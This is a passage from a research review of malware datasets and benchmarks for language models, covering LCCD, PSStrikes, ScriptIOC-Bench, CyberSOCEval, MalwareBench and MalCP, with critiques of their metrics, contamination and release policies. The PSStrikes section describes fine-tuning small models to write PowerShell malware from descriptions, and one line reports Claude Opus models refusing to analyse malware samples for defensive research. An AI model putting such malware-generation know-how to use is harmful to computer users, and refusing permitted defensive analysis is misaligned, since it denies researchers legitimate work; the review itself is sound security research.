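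The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on part of the dataset and compared its answers with reference answers. The main score was semantic similarity, which another model calculates from how close two texts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The model averaged 0.634 across 43 kinds of task. It scored slightly higher, 0.655, on naming malware families, even though it named none of them correctly.

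It had usually written the word "classification" where the family name belonged. Its reports resembled the references in structure and vocabulary, which was enough for a fairly high similarity score. By comparison, always answering "Winwebsec", a family of fake antivirus programs, would have been right about 13% of the time if the test had the same mix of families as LCCD.

A score of zero probably reflects a fault in how the model learned to format its answers, so the labels may not be the cause. To save computing time, the team used only 8,000 of the question-and-answer pairs in the main fine-tuning stage. More training might fix the problem, but the result shows that a similarity score gives little indication of whether a report is correct.

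A report that the team published from the trained model has the same fault. The model found no network functions in a program, yet labeled it a downloader, a type of malware that fetches other programs over a network. It also identified the program as AgentTesla, which LCCD itself lists as a stealer. The report rates the threat level as low and, on the next line, labels the program malicious.

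## PSStrikes: PowerShell malware described by human annotators

Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, mostly at the University of Naples Federico II, published the PSStrikes dataset in June 2026 in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. It pairs 817 malicious scripts and 1,127 malicious one-line commands with English descriptions. People reviewed the description of every script, whereas the text in LCCD came from templates and language models and had almost no human review. All the code in PSStrikes is in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. Administrators use it to manage computers, and attackers like it because it is already on the machine. PSStrikes has no benign samples, so it cannot by itself teach a model to tell malware from ordinary scripts.

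PSStrikes trains models to write code from a description, the reverse of what MalS and AutoMalDesc train them to do. Pianese and colleagues wanted to find out what attackers could do by training their own small models, and they argue that defenders need to know this. The same pairs of scripts and descriptions could train a model to explain scripts, but the team did not try it.

### Selecting the scripts

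The scripts came from GitHub collections, malware repositories such as MalwareBazaar, the security-testing frameworks Nishang and PowerSploit, and an earlier research dataset. Chai, Ying and colleagues (2022) built that dataset for *Invoke-Deobfuscation* from about two million files that the security company QI-ANXIN gathered in the first five months of 2021. About 1.1 million of the files were usable PowerShell scripts, but many were copies that differed only in details such as a web address. Chai and colleagues therefore replaced every piece of quoted text with the same placeholder and kept one script of each pattern, which left 39,713 scripts.

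The Naples team needed far fewer scripts. They discarded files in other formats and scripts that would not run, and manually removed scripts with the same logic as others. They also limited scripts to about 250 lines so that they would fit into the input of a small model, because the team was interested in attackers without expensive hardware. They note that models also tend to lose accuracy on long inputs. This selection left 830 scripts. The length limit excludes large toolkits. Pianese and colleagues believe the remaining scripts still cover the most common and dangerous types of PowerShell malware, but they do not report how many scripts the limit removed or what those scripts did.

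The one-line commands come from an earlier paper, *The Power of Words*, by Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024), whose team overlaps with the PSStrikes team. They collected the commands from three security-testing frameworks and several ethical hacking websites. They kept a command's existing description if it was good enough. Often it named only the general technique, so they added what the command did. They also wrote descriptions for commands that had none.

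### Making obfuscated scripts readable

Some of the 830 scripts were obfuscated. Pianese and colleagues wanted readable versions because a model trained on obfuscated scripts would have to learn both writing malware and disguising it. Malware authors usually write the program first and then run it through a tool that disguises it. Readable versions also help annotators, who have to understand a script before describing it.

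The team used a detection tool to find obfuscated scripts and counted a script as obfuscated if the tool flagged even one line. They then cleaned the flagged scripts in two stages.

| Stage | Share still flagged | Scripts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 25% | 208 |
| After automatic cleaning with PowerDecode | 11% | 91 |
| After manual cleaning | 1.53% | 13 |

Two junior analysts did the manual work with some help from a language model, which the paper does not name for licensing reasons. The lead author checked that each repaired passage fitted the rest of the script. The team dropped the last 13 scripts, leaving 817.

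The falling percentages show that the scripts look more normal, but they don't show that the cleaned scripts still do the same things. Chai and colleagues, who were promoting a rival tool, tested PowerDecode on 32 obfuscated scripts that contacted a network. It produced a cleaned version with the same network activity for only 12 of them. In some of the other cases, PowerDecode may have returned the script unchanged, and the detection tool would probably have flagged it again. A cleaned script that had lost part of its behaviour would be harder to notice. The Naples team could have run each script in their sandbox before and after cleaning to compare the results, but they don't report doing so.

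Cleaning may also explain some repetition in the dataset. Pianese and colleagues found that 97.95% of the samples have unique code, which means about 40 are repeats. Liguori and colleagues had counted only six repeats among the one-line commands, so most of the 40 are probably scripts. The team had removed duplicates by hand, but they did so before cleaning, and scripts that look different when obfuscated can contain the same underlying code.

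### Two levels of description

Each script has a short summary of its purpose and a step-by-step account of how it works. A harmless script for a library might have these two descriptions, both invented here:

- **Summary:** "The script reminds borrowers about overdue books."
- **Steps:** "Open the list of current loans. Select the loans whose due date has passed. Look up each borrower's email address. Send each borrower a message with the title and the fee. Record the date of the message in the loan list."

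Each step corresponds to one or a few lines of code and names the parts of Windows that the script uses. The steps are phrased as commands because the team wanted them to resemble instructions an attacker might give a language model.

Descriptions average 105 tokens across the whole dataset, a length that Pianese and colleagues consider typical of real instructions to a model. But this average includes one-line commands, whose descriptions averaged only 16 tokens in the 2024 dataset. The descriptions of scripts must therefore average more than 200 tokens, for roughly 900 tokens of code. A person could write such a detailed description only after deciding how the malware should work, or after reading the finished script, as the annotators did, so the model's task is closer to translation than to design.

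The level of detail in PSStrikes is an advantage for training a model to explain malware. An analyst could check a PSStrikes description against the code step by step, whereas AutoMalDesc's descriptions mostly give an overall impression of a script. However, a list of neutral commands does not explain why a step is harmful, so the model would have to learn that from the summary.

### Five criteria and three rounds of review

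The two junior analysts drafted the descriptions, again with help from a language model. The lead author reviewed them, and then all the authors had to approve them. The reviewers applied five criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Procedural sequencing | The steps are in the order in which the script carries them out |
| Completeness | No important step is missing, from preparation to the final action |
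| Technical fidelity | The description names the right Windows functions and components |
| Contextual grounding | It correctly identifies the settings and other parts of the system that the script affects |
| Syntactic consistency | The style is formal, uniform and imperative |

The first four concern accuracy, and a reviewer can check them only by reading the code, so they are much more demanding than AutoMalDesc's automatic checks. The workload was also realistic. Each of the two analysts had about 409 scripts to describe, while each of MalS's five reviewers had about 17,900 summaries to review. At half an hour per script, the drafting would have taken each analyst about five weeks.

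Pianese and colleagues call the dataset "human-labeled", which is fair if it means people took responsibility for the text. They don't report how much of the wording came from the model or how often the analysts changed it.

The annotators also reviewed one another's descriptions. They initially accepted 87%, and the lead author settled the remaining 13%, or about 106 if the percentages refer to the 817 scripts. The paper calls this review an "inter-rater reliability protocol", but the 87% measures how often annotators accepted someone else's description, not how often they independently reached the same one.

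Suppose a script copies documents to a server and then deletes the originals, and the first analyst forgets to mention the deletion. A second analyst's description will reveal the omission if it is written independently, but an analyst who reads the first description beforehand will probably think it complete and can easily overlook the missing step. The language model adds to this risk because both analysts may believe the same fluently written mistake.

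A high acceptance rate can also result from careless review, although the 13% shows that the reviewers did not approve everything. Cohen's kappa can't correct for carelessness because it needs two independent answers for each script, and here there is only one. The team could have tested the reviewers by putting deliberate errors into some of the descriptions and counting how many they caught.

The paper mentions no new review of the one-line commands, and the original check missed at least one error. In a test example that Liguori and colleagues published, the description refers to a program that lists the contents of folders, but the reference command runs a program that displays passwords saved in web browsers. A model trained on the dataset also produced the password program, and Liguori and colleagues present this as a correct answer. Since nothing in the description points to that program,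 the model had probably seen a nearly identical command in training, which would mean that the training and test sets overlapped.

### How much of it is real-world malware

Some of the 817 scripts are clearly "real-world" malware, as Pianese and colleagues repeatedly describe them, since analysts had shared them on malware repositories or QI-ANXIN had collected them. But the Nishang and PowerSploit scripts come from tools for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission to test its defences. MITRE ATT&CK's *PowerSploit* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and tools, describes PowerSploit as a framework for this purpose. Two of the GitHub collections are advertised as scripts "for hackers", and Pianese and colleagues don't show that anyone used those scripts in a crime.

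The team criticises another dataset, RedShell, for relying on standard frameworks such as Nishang, because they say such samples lack the complexity of genuine malware. If they are right, the same objection applies to part of PSStrikes, and the paper doesn't report how many scripts came from each source.

The low level of obfuscation suggests that published tools could make up a large share of the scripts. Pianese and colleagues call obfuscation "pervasive" in modern malware, yet three-quarters of their scripts had no line flagged as obfuscated when they collected them. People have little reason to obfuscate code they want others to read. But this is only indirect evidence, because some repositories may also contain scripts that an analyst had already deobfuscated.

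Criminals do use public testing tools. MITRE ATT&CK's *Empire* (2019) describes one of the frameworks that supplied one-line commands, and cites a joint report that listed it among five public hacking tools widely used by attackers. A script from Empire may therefore be identical to one found on a victim's computer. However, Liguori and colleagues note that some of their commands contain placeholders for the user to fill in, so those commands come from instructions rather than a recorded attack. The dataset is best described as public malicious PowerShell code, only some of which analysts have found in attacks.

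### Measuring overlap in behaviour

Pianese and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, to test whether the dataset could teach a model to write malware. They then gave the models 236 descriptions held out of training and compared each generated script with the original.

Two scripts can do the same thing with very different code, so the team compared what they did when run. They ran each script in a Windows sandbox, which they reset every time, and checked the logs against 198 detection rules, most of them looking for a particular kind of suspicious activity. Each script thus had a set of rules that it had triggered, and the team compared the two sets using the Jaccard index:

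overlap = rules triggered by both scripts / rules triggered by at least one of them

Suppose the original triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the generated script triggers B, C, D and E. They have three rules in common out of five distinct rules, so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. Missing A and adding E both lower the overlap. If the generated script had triggered exactly A, B, C and D, the overlap would have been 100%, which the team calls an exact match.

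The best model had a median overlap of 84.5%. It matched the original's rules exactly in 48.4% of cases, compared with 31% to 47% for the other three models. The median difference between a generated script and its original was one rule. Compressing the best model to run on cheaper hardware reduced its exact matches to 35.9%.

These figures exclude 24 of the 236 test items because the original script triggered no rules, which left nothing to compare. About 6.6% of the best model's output contained syntax errors, and it is unclear whether generated scripts that could not run were counted as failures, which would be reasonable. The 48.4% figure cannot be a share of all 212 remaining items, since 102 matches would be 48.1% and 103 would be 48.6%. It must come from a somewhat different set of results, perhaps one that leaves out some failures.

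### Similar alarms, different results

A failed attempt can still trigger a detection rule. A script that sends an empty file to a server by mistake might trigger the same rules as one that sends a stolen document. Another 28 of the rules use PowerShell's own log, which can record the text of the code as it runs. A generated script could trigger some of these because its wording resembles the original's.

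Pianese and colleagues don't report how much two unrelated scripts in the dataset overlap, which would help in interpreting the score of 84.5%. That score would be less impressive if unrelated scripts typically overlapped by 50% than if they had almost no overlap. The team removed a few rules that any PowerShell script would trigger, but malware of the same general type will still trigger many of the same rules.

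The results also combine scripts with one-line commands, with no separate scores for the two groups. The team put 15% of the scripts (about 123) and 10% of the commands (about 113) into the test set, so the model had to write only a single line for nearly half of the test. The best model had about 103 exact matches. It is possible, though unlikely, that almost all of these were commands, so the published figures can't show how well any of the models wrote complete scripts.

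Pianese and colleagues ran the scripts with Windows' security features switched off, assuming that the attacker had already broken in. They also installed the tools that some scripts depend on and supplied artificial replies to network requests. This is a sensible way to observe what a script would do if nothing stopped it, but it provides no evidence that the generated malware would work on a protected computer. The researchers state that they did not set out to test this.

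### How much the dataset itself contributed

The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so readers cannot calculate how much PSStrikes improved them. It mentions only that preliminary tests found the models at that stage too inaccurate to produce working PowerShell malware. One table compares "Base" and compressed models, but "Base" means a fine-tuned model at full precision.

The 2024 study did include such a comparison for one-line commands. Before fine-tuning, its three small models were almost useless and often wrote Python instead of PowerShell. Afterwards, they scored about 88% on a measure of how closely the generated commands' recorded activity matched the originals'. ChatGPT 3.5, which had no training on the dataset, scored 82.9%, so its commands also behaved much like the originals. Their wording was much less similar, with a BLEU score of 7, compared with 17 to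 22 for the fine-tuned models.

The models in the 2026 study are more capable than the small ones from 2024, so they may have started from a higher level. Their training data may also have included some of the test scripts, since PowerSploit and other sources have been on GitHub for years. Pianese and colleagues call this risk "mathematically negligible" because they had deobfuscated the scripts and written new descriptions. But about three-quarters of the scripts had not been flagged as obfuscated, so their code may be much the same as the public version, which a model could have memorized even though the descriptions are new.

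Testing the same models before fine-tuning would have shown how well they already performed. Fine-tuning another copy on harmless PowerShell scripts would have shown whether they needed examples of malware or just more training on the language. In *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, Paganini (2026) reports a case from June 2026 in which the security company Huntress recovered a PowerShell script from a compromised server. The attacker had used the script to map the victim's network and had almost certainly created it by prompting an AI model until the result worked. The report does not identify the model, but this kind of repeated prompting does not require a special dataset.

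## Tests of how well language models read malware

Testing how well a model reads malware requires correct answers to compare with its verdicts, lists or explanations. Pianese and colleagues, by contrast, tested generated scripts and could run a script and compare its effects with the original's. MalP's reference answers are summaries that a model drafted, and Folkertsma's comparison of code forms in Delft relied on labels that a language model had screened. The other main sources of reference answers are analysts, sandbox reports, package reviews and public security notices.

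| Test set | What the model reads | Task | Size | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScriptIOC-Bench | Malicious scripts | List addresses and files | 634 scripts | Two security experts |
| CyberSOCEval (malware part) | Sandbox reports | Multiple-choice questions | 609 questions | A language model, then experts |
| MalwareBench | JavaScript packages | Malicious or not | 14,214 packages | Automatic tools and reviewers |
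| MalCP | Python packages | Detect and describe malware | 1,659 malicious packages | Public advisories |

### Indicators listed by analysts

An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack, such as a web address or file name, that defenders can block or look for on other computers. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find these indicators by reading a malicious script without running it. The benchmark, released in September 2026, covers JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript, an older Windows scripting language. The model must list the web addresses, domain names, IP addresses and files involved in the attack.

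Two security experts wrote the answer key. They drafted rules after reviewing 32 scripts, independently annotated another 32, discussed their differences and refined the rules. They then annotated the remaining 570. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before discussion, or whether both of them annotated all 570. An agreement figure would have helped readers interpret the models' scores, because a model shouldn't be expected to reach 100 out of 100 if one expert's list would score only, say, 85 against the other's.

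The experts kept an indicator only if the script alone determines it. A sandbox report would be a less suitable answer key because it can include addresses that the script receives from a server and miss others if the malware detects the sandbox. Automatic tools still influenced the benchmark. The experts used VirusTotal to judge whether an address was harmless. The 251 recent scripts came from the scanning site Filescan.io, and the team chose only those with at least one known indicator, which probably excludes some that hide their indicators best.

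Kim and colleagues also graded the indicators by how hard they are to recover. A script can contain an address such as `library.example/fees` in full, or store it in two halves or in a standard encoding that any decoder can reverse. In the hardest cases, the script builds the address through its own logic, for example in a loop that produces one letter at a time. The table shows the percentage of each kind that four of the models found, with an overall score.

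| Model | Written in full | Standard encoding or splitting | Script's own logic | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92 | 80 | 35 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 78 | 46 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 88 | 61 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 17 | 2 | 29 |

The third column combines several figures that the team reports separately. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

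F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.6 Terra had a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 62.4%, so its F1 was 65.4. The best pattern-matching tool scored 22.4.

Almost half of the indicators (1,230 of 2,580) depend on the script's logic, so they largely determine the overall score. Loops were the hardest because the model must track values through many steps. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 9% of the indicators built in loops and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 17%. The team gave Qwen3-8B additional training and a set of decoding tools, which could reverse standard encodings but could not run code. Its precision rose from 31% to 48%, but it still found only 1% to 3% of the indicators that depend on a script's logic. An analyst would often run the difficult part of a script in a sandbox, and the benchmark doesn't measure what a model could do with one.

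When smaller models failed to find an address, they often copied an example from their instructions. Copied examples made up 53% of the wrong answers from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only about 8% of those from the 480-billion-parameter one. The strongest models more often gave an address with a few characters missing or changed. These errors are harder for an analyst to dismiss than copied examples because the address looks real, and it could belong to someone else.

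The recent JavaScript samples average about 326,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to complete a usable response for 56% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused to analyse the samples, so Kim and colleagues left both out of the results.

### Questions about sandbox reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, gave models sandbox reports instead of the malware's code. The researchers ran five types of Windows malware, including ransomware and password stealers, in CrowdStrike's sandbox. Llama 3.2 90B wrote multiple-choice questions and answers from the reports, and a language model rejected invalid ones. Security experts then checked every remaining question and edited it where necessary.

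A question can have up to ten correct answers, and the model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. The models answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly. A model can score this low even if it judges most of the options correctly. For example, if a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 87% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets all eight right only about 33% of the time (0.87⁸).

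*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a second score for the same test, which gives partial credit using the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Pianese and colleagues used for detection rules. A model that selects two of three correct options and no wrong ones scores 2/3 instead of zero. The partial score better shows how much a model understood, but the strict score is closer to what an analyst needs when any missed behaviour could matter.

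Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not improve as much here as they do in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained them to reason about security analysis. Filtering the reports to shorten them did not affect the scores, which suggests that length was not the main problem, even though a full prompt can contain 128,000 tokens.

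Filtering may also have had no effect because models answered some questions from general knowledge. One question in a simplified example that Deason and colleagues published asks which Windows function best indicates a named attack technique. A security student could answer it without the report. The actual questions may depend more on the reports, and comparing models' scores with and without the reports would be the best way to find out.

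The answer key also depends on what happened in the sandbox. If a sample detected the sandbox and did nothing harmful, the answer key would match the report but give a misleading picture of the malware. The reports include matches from the sandbox's own detection rules, so some of the analysis is already done. CyberSOCEval therefore tests whether a model can interpret a security product's output, which is useful to analysts but different from understanding a program.

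The scores come from 2025 models and do not measure how well current models perform. Input length also limited follow-up testing. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* reports no results for the malware questions because its models were trained on inputs of at most 8,000 tokens, and even the shortened reports have about 32,000.

### Labels for apps and packages

CAMA, which He, She and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models can identify functions in Android malware. It relies on decompiled apps with existing family labels. Like the repository labels behind MalS, a family label covers a whole program and can't show which functions do the harm, so a tester needs other evidence to mark a model's choice. Several of the same researchers later examined malware behaviour in more detail in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"*

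MalwareBench also has labels for whole programs, which are packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Attackers publish harmful packages there and hope that developers will install them. The dataset has 3,523 malicious packages and 10,691 "neutral" ones, in which nobody has found malicious code. Researchers reviewed all the malicious packages after automatic tools had flagged them. But they checked only about 900 of the neutral ones, according to Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*. If 1% of the other 9,800 were malicious, about 98 labels would be wrong.

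Zahan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 5,115 of the packages. The models reviewed each file in several rounds, and a package counted as malicious if any file scored above 0.5 for malware.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Neutral packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL rules | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 684 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 195 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3 |

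These models are now old, but they already scored high on this kind of task. The packages were mostly small, because a budget of $3,000 ruled out the largest ones, and most of the malicious files involved simple attacks. Three of the five authors work for Socket, the company that uses the tested system commercially.

GPT-3.5's mistakes show why a verdict alone is not enough. In 173 of its 195 false alarms, it described malicious behaviour that was not in the file, usually when the file was empty or nearly so. One file contained only the words "place holder", and the model's output described the code as probably collecting system information and sending it to a server.

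The labels used to score a model can also be hard to justify. GPT-4 found one package suspicious because its installation step named a tool used in security testing, but gave it a malware score of only 0.3. This counted as a missed detection, although Zahan and colleagues could not tell what the package was meant to do either.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters at the scale of a public registry. Socket's system reviews about 17 million package versions every three months. At the rate GPT-4 showed in the test, that volume would produce about 17,000 false alarms, and at GPT-3.5's rate, more than a million.

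### Descriptions from public advisories

Security companies publish advisories, short notices that warn people about a harmful package. Advisories are an attractive source of annotations because they are written for people and already name the package. But a developer mainly needs to know that the package is dangerous and should be removed, so an advisory might read, "`examplepkg` is malicious. Uninstall it and change your passwords." This invented notice would fit thousands of packages and gives a model almost no information about the code.

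Even a more specific notice can leave out a great deal. An advisory from the security company Snyk describes the Python package 10Cent11 as opening a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the victim's computer. It adds that the server's address is fixed in the code and that the attacker gains full control, as is true of reverse shells in general. The notice doesn't explain how the attack starts. An outline of the package's code shows a custom installation step, which suggests that the attack starts as soon as someone installs the package. A model that explained this would give a fuller account of the attack than the reference text does.

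Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures (TTPs) in Interpreted Malware*, found longer public reports for only 572 of the 5,890 malicious packages they had collected (9.7%). One report often covers many packages, and the 54 reports used in the team's main test covered 365, or nearly seven each on average. Older reports were often brief. One from July 2017 described how 39 packages imitated the names of popular ones, but did not analyse what they did after installation.

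Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each package into a sequence of attack steps, then compared those steps with the ones in the reports. They report that it found 90% of the steps and got 99% in the right order. By their formulas, the second figure can't be higher than the first, because a step has to be found before it can be in the right order. They may have scored the order only for the steps GPT-4 found. Neither formula penalizes invented steps, so a model could improve its score by listing every common attack.

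MalCP uses Snyk's advisories on a larger scale. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, matched 7,377 malicious Python packages from three public datasets to Snyk descriptions. They kept 1,659, including all 461 larger than 10 kilobytes, which raised the share of large packages from about 6% to 28%. This makes MalCP harder than a random selection, since the harmful part of a large package can be a tiny fraction of the code. GPT-4o correctly classified 78% of the large packages and the harmless ones tested with them, compared with about 96% for the medium and small groups.

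Gao and colleagues used MalCP to test a method that selects the most suspicious parts of a package and shows only those to a language model. GPT-4o then scored the model's explanation against Snyk's description on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct. The explanation scored 0 if the model had called the package benign. The published average therefore depends on both how often the model detected malware and how well it described it. Dividing the average by the share of malware detected gives the average score for detected packages, assuming that both results cover the same packages.

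| System | Malware detected | Published average | Average for detected malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 2.60 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4o with selected code | 95.3% | 2.72 | 2.86 |
| Llama 3 | 47.7% | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3 with selected code | 97.7% | 2.06 | 2.11 |

Selecting the code helped both models detect more malware but did not improve their descriptions. Llama 3's descriptions became noticeably worse, perhaps because it received only fragments of each package. The benefit for detection may be smaller with newer models. On 600 of the packages, Qwen3.5-Flash had an F1 of 96.0 when given the code directly and 97.8 when given selected code.

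Two security practitioners scored a sample of explanations to check the LLM judge, GPT-4o. On factual accuracy, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.73 with the practitioners' average, and the practitioners' scores correlated at 0.70 with each other. Gao and colleagues give the sample size as 200, but their significance values are much too weak for a sample that large and would fit one of about 30 to 75. Whatever the sample size, the check shows only that GPT-4o compares an explanation with an advisory much as a person would. If the only detail in the advisory is that a package steals data, a vague explanation can match it as well as a precise one.

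### Near-copies of the same malware

Kurlandski and colleagues found repeated code in SOREL-20M, and it is a problem in package datasets too. An attacker might publish one password stealer under 50 package names, changing only the name and the server's address. If a random split puts 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set, a model can get all 10 right from memory. Even without a training stage, the test can be misleading, because recognising this one stealer counts as ten successes.

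Malicious packages are especially likely to repeat one another. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 19.2% of their packages followed the same sequence of attack steps. Zahan and colleagues warn that repeated attacks may have skewed MalwareBench. They had the models read each distinct file only once but still scored every package separately.

Gao and colleagues took the most care over this problem. Before splitting their data, they removed packages with the same name and version, the same hash or very similar code. They also kept all the files from a package on the same side of the split. They don't report how similar two packages had to be for one to be removed, or how many they removed. Three packages in their published examples, hypedrop, pipcoloradds and pythonsqliteaddition, contain functions with the same unusual names, including `NoDebugg` and `auto_copy_wallet`. If all three are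 in MalCP, some closely related packages remained after the removal.

Kim and colleagues do not describe any search for near-copies. The 781 domain entries in their older JavaScript samples include only 561 different domains, so some scripts probably come from the same attackers. The team took the 1,100 malicious scripts for Qwen3-8B's additional training from the same collection. None of those scripts is in the test set, but some could be near-copies of test scripts. Such overlap might explain part of the improvement in rejoining split text, from 28% to 38%.

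CyberSOCEval has milder repetition. Deason and colleagues had the model write questions on eight topics for each report, so several questions can depend on the same piece of malware. The 609 questions therefore provide less independent evidence than questions about 609 separate samples would.

Splitting the data by date offers some protection, because the model trains on older malware and is tested only on newer samples. The newer samples can still include old code that an attacker has republished, so a date split works best together with a search for similar code.

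### Malware the model has already read about

A model may have read about a sample during its original training, which is called contamination. If an advisory states that `examplepkg` steals browser passwords, the model could give the right answer from the name without understanding the code. Removing near-copies from a dataset doesn't prevent contamination, because the advisory is elsewhere on the internet.

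The risk that a model saw the test data during training is particularly high for MalCP, because its packages come from public collections, its reference answers are public, and Gao and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by date. The code excerpts in their examples also include the package's name and version. Replacing the names would remove the easiest clue, though a model might still recognise distinctive code.

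Zahan and colleagues used packages released both before and after the models' training data ended, in September 2021 for GPT-3.5 and April 2023 for GPT-4. They report that both models could identify malware from either period, but do not give separate scores for each. MalwareBench is available only on request, so models are less likely to have trained on its labels. Zahan and colleagues acknowledge that its packages may still appear in news stories and blog posts.

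ScriptIOC-Bench has the clearest protection against models having seen its samples in training. Kim and colleagues collected 251 of its scripts between November 2025 and March 2026, after the stated training cutoff of every model tested except GPT-5.6 Terra. The other 383 scripts date from 2015 to 2017 and have long been on GitHub. Comparing the two groups shows how much sample age matters. The hardest indicators to recover are those that depend on a script's own logic, and the table gives the percentage of these that each model recovered.

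| Scripts | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, 2015–2017 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| JavaScript, 2025–2026 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| PowerShell, 2026 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| VBScript, 2026 | 31.4 | 39.7 |

Kim and colleagues point out that their main findings hold for both old and recent scripts, and the order of difficulty is the same. But both models did much worse on the recent JavaScript. Contamination is one possible reason. The recent scripts are also about 24 times as long on average, and many of the old ones follow a regular pattern of trying one download address after another. The old scripts supply about three-quarters of all the indicators, so they strongly affect the overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 65 combines 69 on the old scripts with 53 to 58 on the three recent groups. The lower scores are a better guide to its performance on new malware.

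| Test set | Protection against near-copies | Protection against contamination |
|---|---|---|
| ScriptIOC-Bench | None described | 251 recent scripts, reported separately |
| CyberSOCEval | Several questions can share a report | Questions were new in 2025 but are now public |
| MalwareBench | Models read identical files once, but every package counts | Access on request; packages from before and after the training cutoffs |
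| MalCP | Similar packages removed before the split | None described |

Using recent scripts also protects the test only temporarily, because a model trained in 2027 could have been trained on the scripts from early 2026 and their published answers. Kim and colleagues plan to update ScriptIOC-Bench periodically with new malware, which would keep part of it newer than the models' training data, provided that experts continue to write the answers.

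## How the datasets are released and licensed

Researchers need the same samples to repeat a test, and malware is harder to share than most research data. Joyce and colleagues note that teams who gather a large collection often keep it private. Those who do publish have made different compromises. The table is ordered by how easily a stranger can get malicious code, from hardest to easiest.

| Form of release | Example | What anyone can download | What it leaves out |
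|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | EMBER | Measurements and labels for 1.1 million files | All the programs |
| Hashes with annotations | AutoMalDesc | Hashes, labels and descriptions for 105,813 scripts | All the scripts, which vetted VirusTotal users can get |
| Access on request | BODMAS | Measurements, hashes and family names for 134,435 files | Malware, which approved applicants can get, and all benign programs |
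| Disabled programs | SOREL-20M | About 10 million malware files that will not run as supplied | Benign programs |
| Open download | LCCD | Decompiled code, assembly and raw bytes as text for about 34,700 programs | Little of the code |

### Measurements and hashes

Researchers can use published measurements to compare classifiers that rely on them, but they need the files themselves to try new measurements. EMBER's current format has 2,568 numbers per file, up from 2,381, and the additions include details of a program's digital signature. Researchers who want to calculate the new numbers for the 2018 dataset must first find the files. Harang and Rudd raised this problem when they explained why they were publishing programs as well as measurements.

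Joyce and colleagues supply code that downloads the EMBER2024 files from VirusTotal. A free account is not enough, because VirusTotal reserves file downloads for accounts with special privileges. They acknowledge that a commercial malware feed may cost more than an independent researcher can afford. *Assemblage* (Liu, Saul and colleagues, 2024) also describes VirusTotal as a costly commercial source.

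AutoMalDesc also leaves out its scripts. Apostu and colleagues write that they publish more than 100,000 "script samples", but the entries contain only a hash, labels and a description. VirusTotal makes the scripts available to users who have passed background and compliance checks. Even those users can't check whether the filters used to build the dataset removed the right scripts, because the release covers the 101,277 that passed and leaves out the 55,849 that didn't.

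A researcher without VirusTotal access can still use the hashes to look for the files elsewhere. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of how to make malware detectors harder to fool, set out to use an earlier dataset whose creators had published hashes but no files. The researchers found the malware in VirusShare, a public malware archive. They replaced the benign half with programs from a virtual machine, which they assumed were harmless. Any difference between their scores and those in the earlier work could have come from the new benign files.

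### Access on request

Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) offer the measurements from *BODMAS Malware Dataset* to everyone but send the malware only to people who apply by email. Academics must write from a university address and link to a university page that confirms their affiliation. Company employees must attach a letter on official letterhead explaining the request. All applicants must describe their plans in a few sentences and may share the files only with their co-authors.

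These checks reveal more about who is requesting the files than about how they will use them. Yang and colleagues list more than 100 organisations that have requested the dataset, including Microsoft, universities on several continents, and military and police universities in China.

It is also unclear what applicants receive. The web page offers the "original" malware files, but Yang's (2021) conference slides describe sharing only "disarmed" ones. Someone who plans to run the samples in a sandbox would need to know which kind they will get.

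This kind of access depends on someone continuing to answer email requests. Yang has since graduated, and in October 2023 the team redirected requests to another student. IMDEA Software's *Driving in the Cloud Dataset* had similar rules until March 2016, when the team stopped distributing its malware because the data were three years old and the students on the project were graduating. Anyone checking a result based on that dataset now has to find the files elsewhere.

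### Disabled programs

Harang and Rudd changed two settings in the header of each SOREL-20M malware file so that Windows won't run it, and left the rest of the file intact. Researchers can still disassemble and decompile the code, but they can't produce a sandbox report from the file as supplied. The change protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker. Sophos AI manages the dataset's listing on Amazon's cloud service, where anyone can download the files without an Amazon account.

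The hash published for each file is that of the original, not the altered copy. This makes it easy to find the same malware in other datasets, but the downloaded copy has a different hash, so users can't use the published one to confirm that the download is intact.

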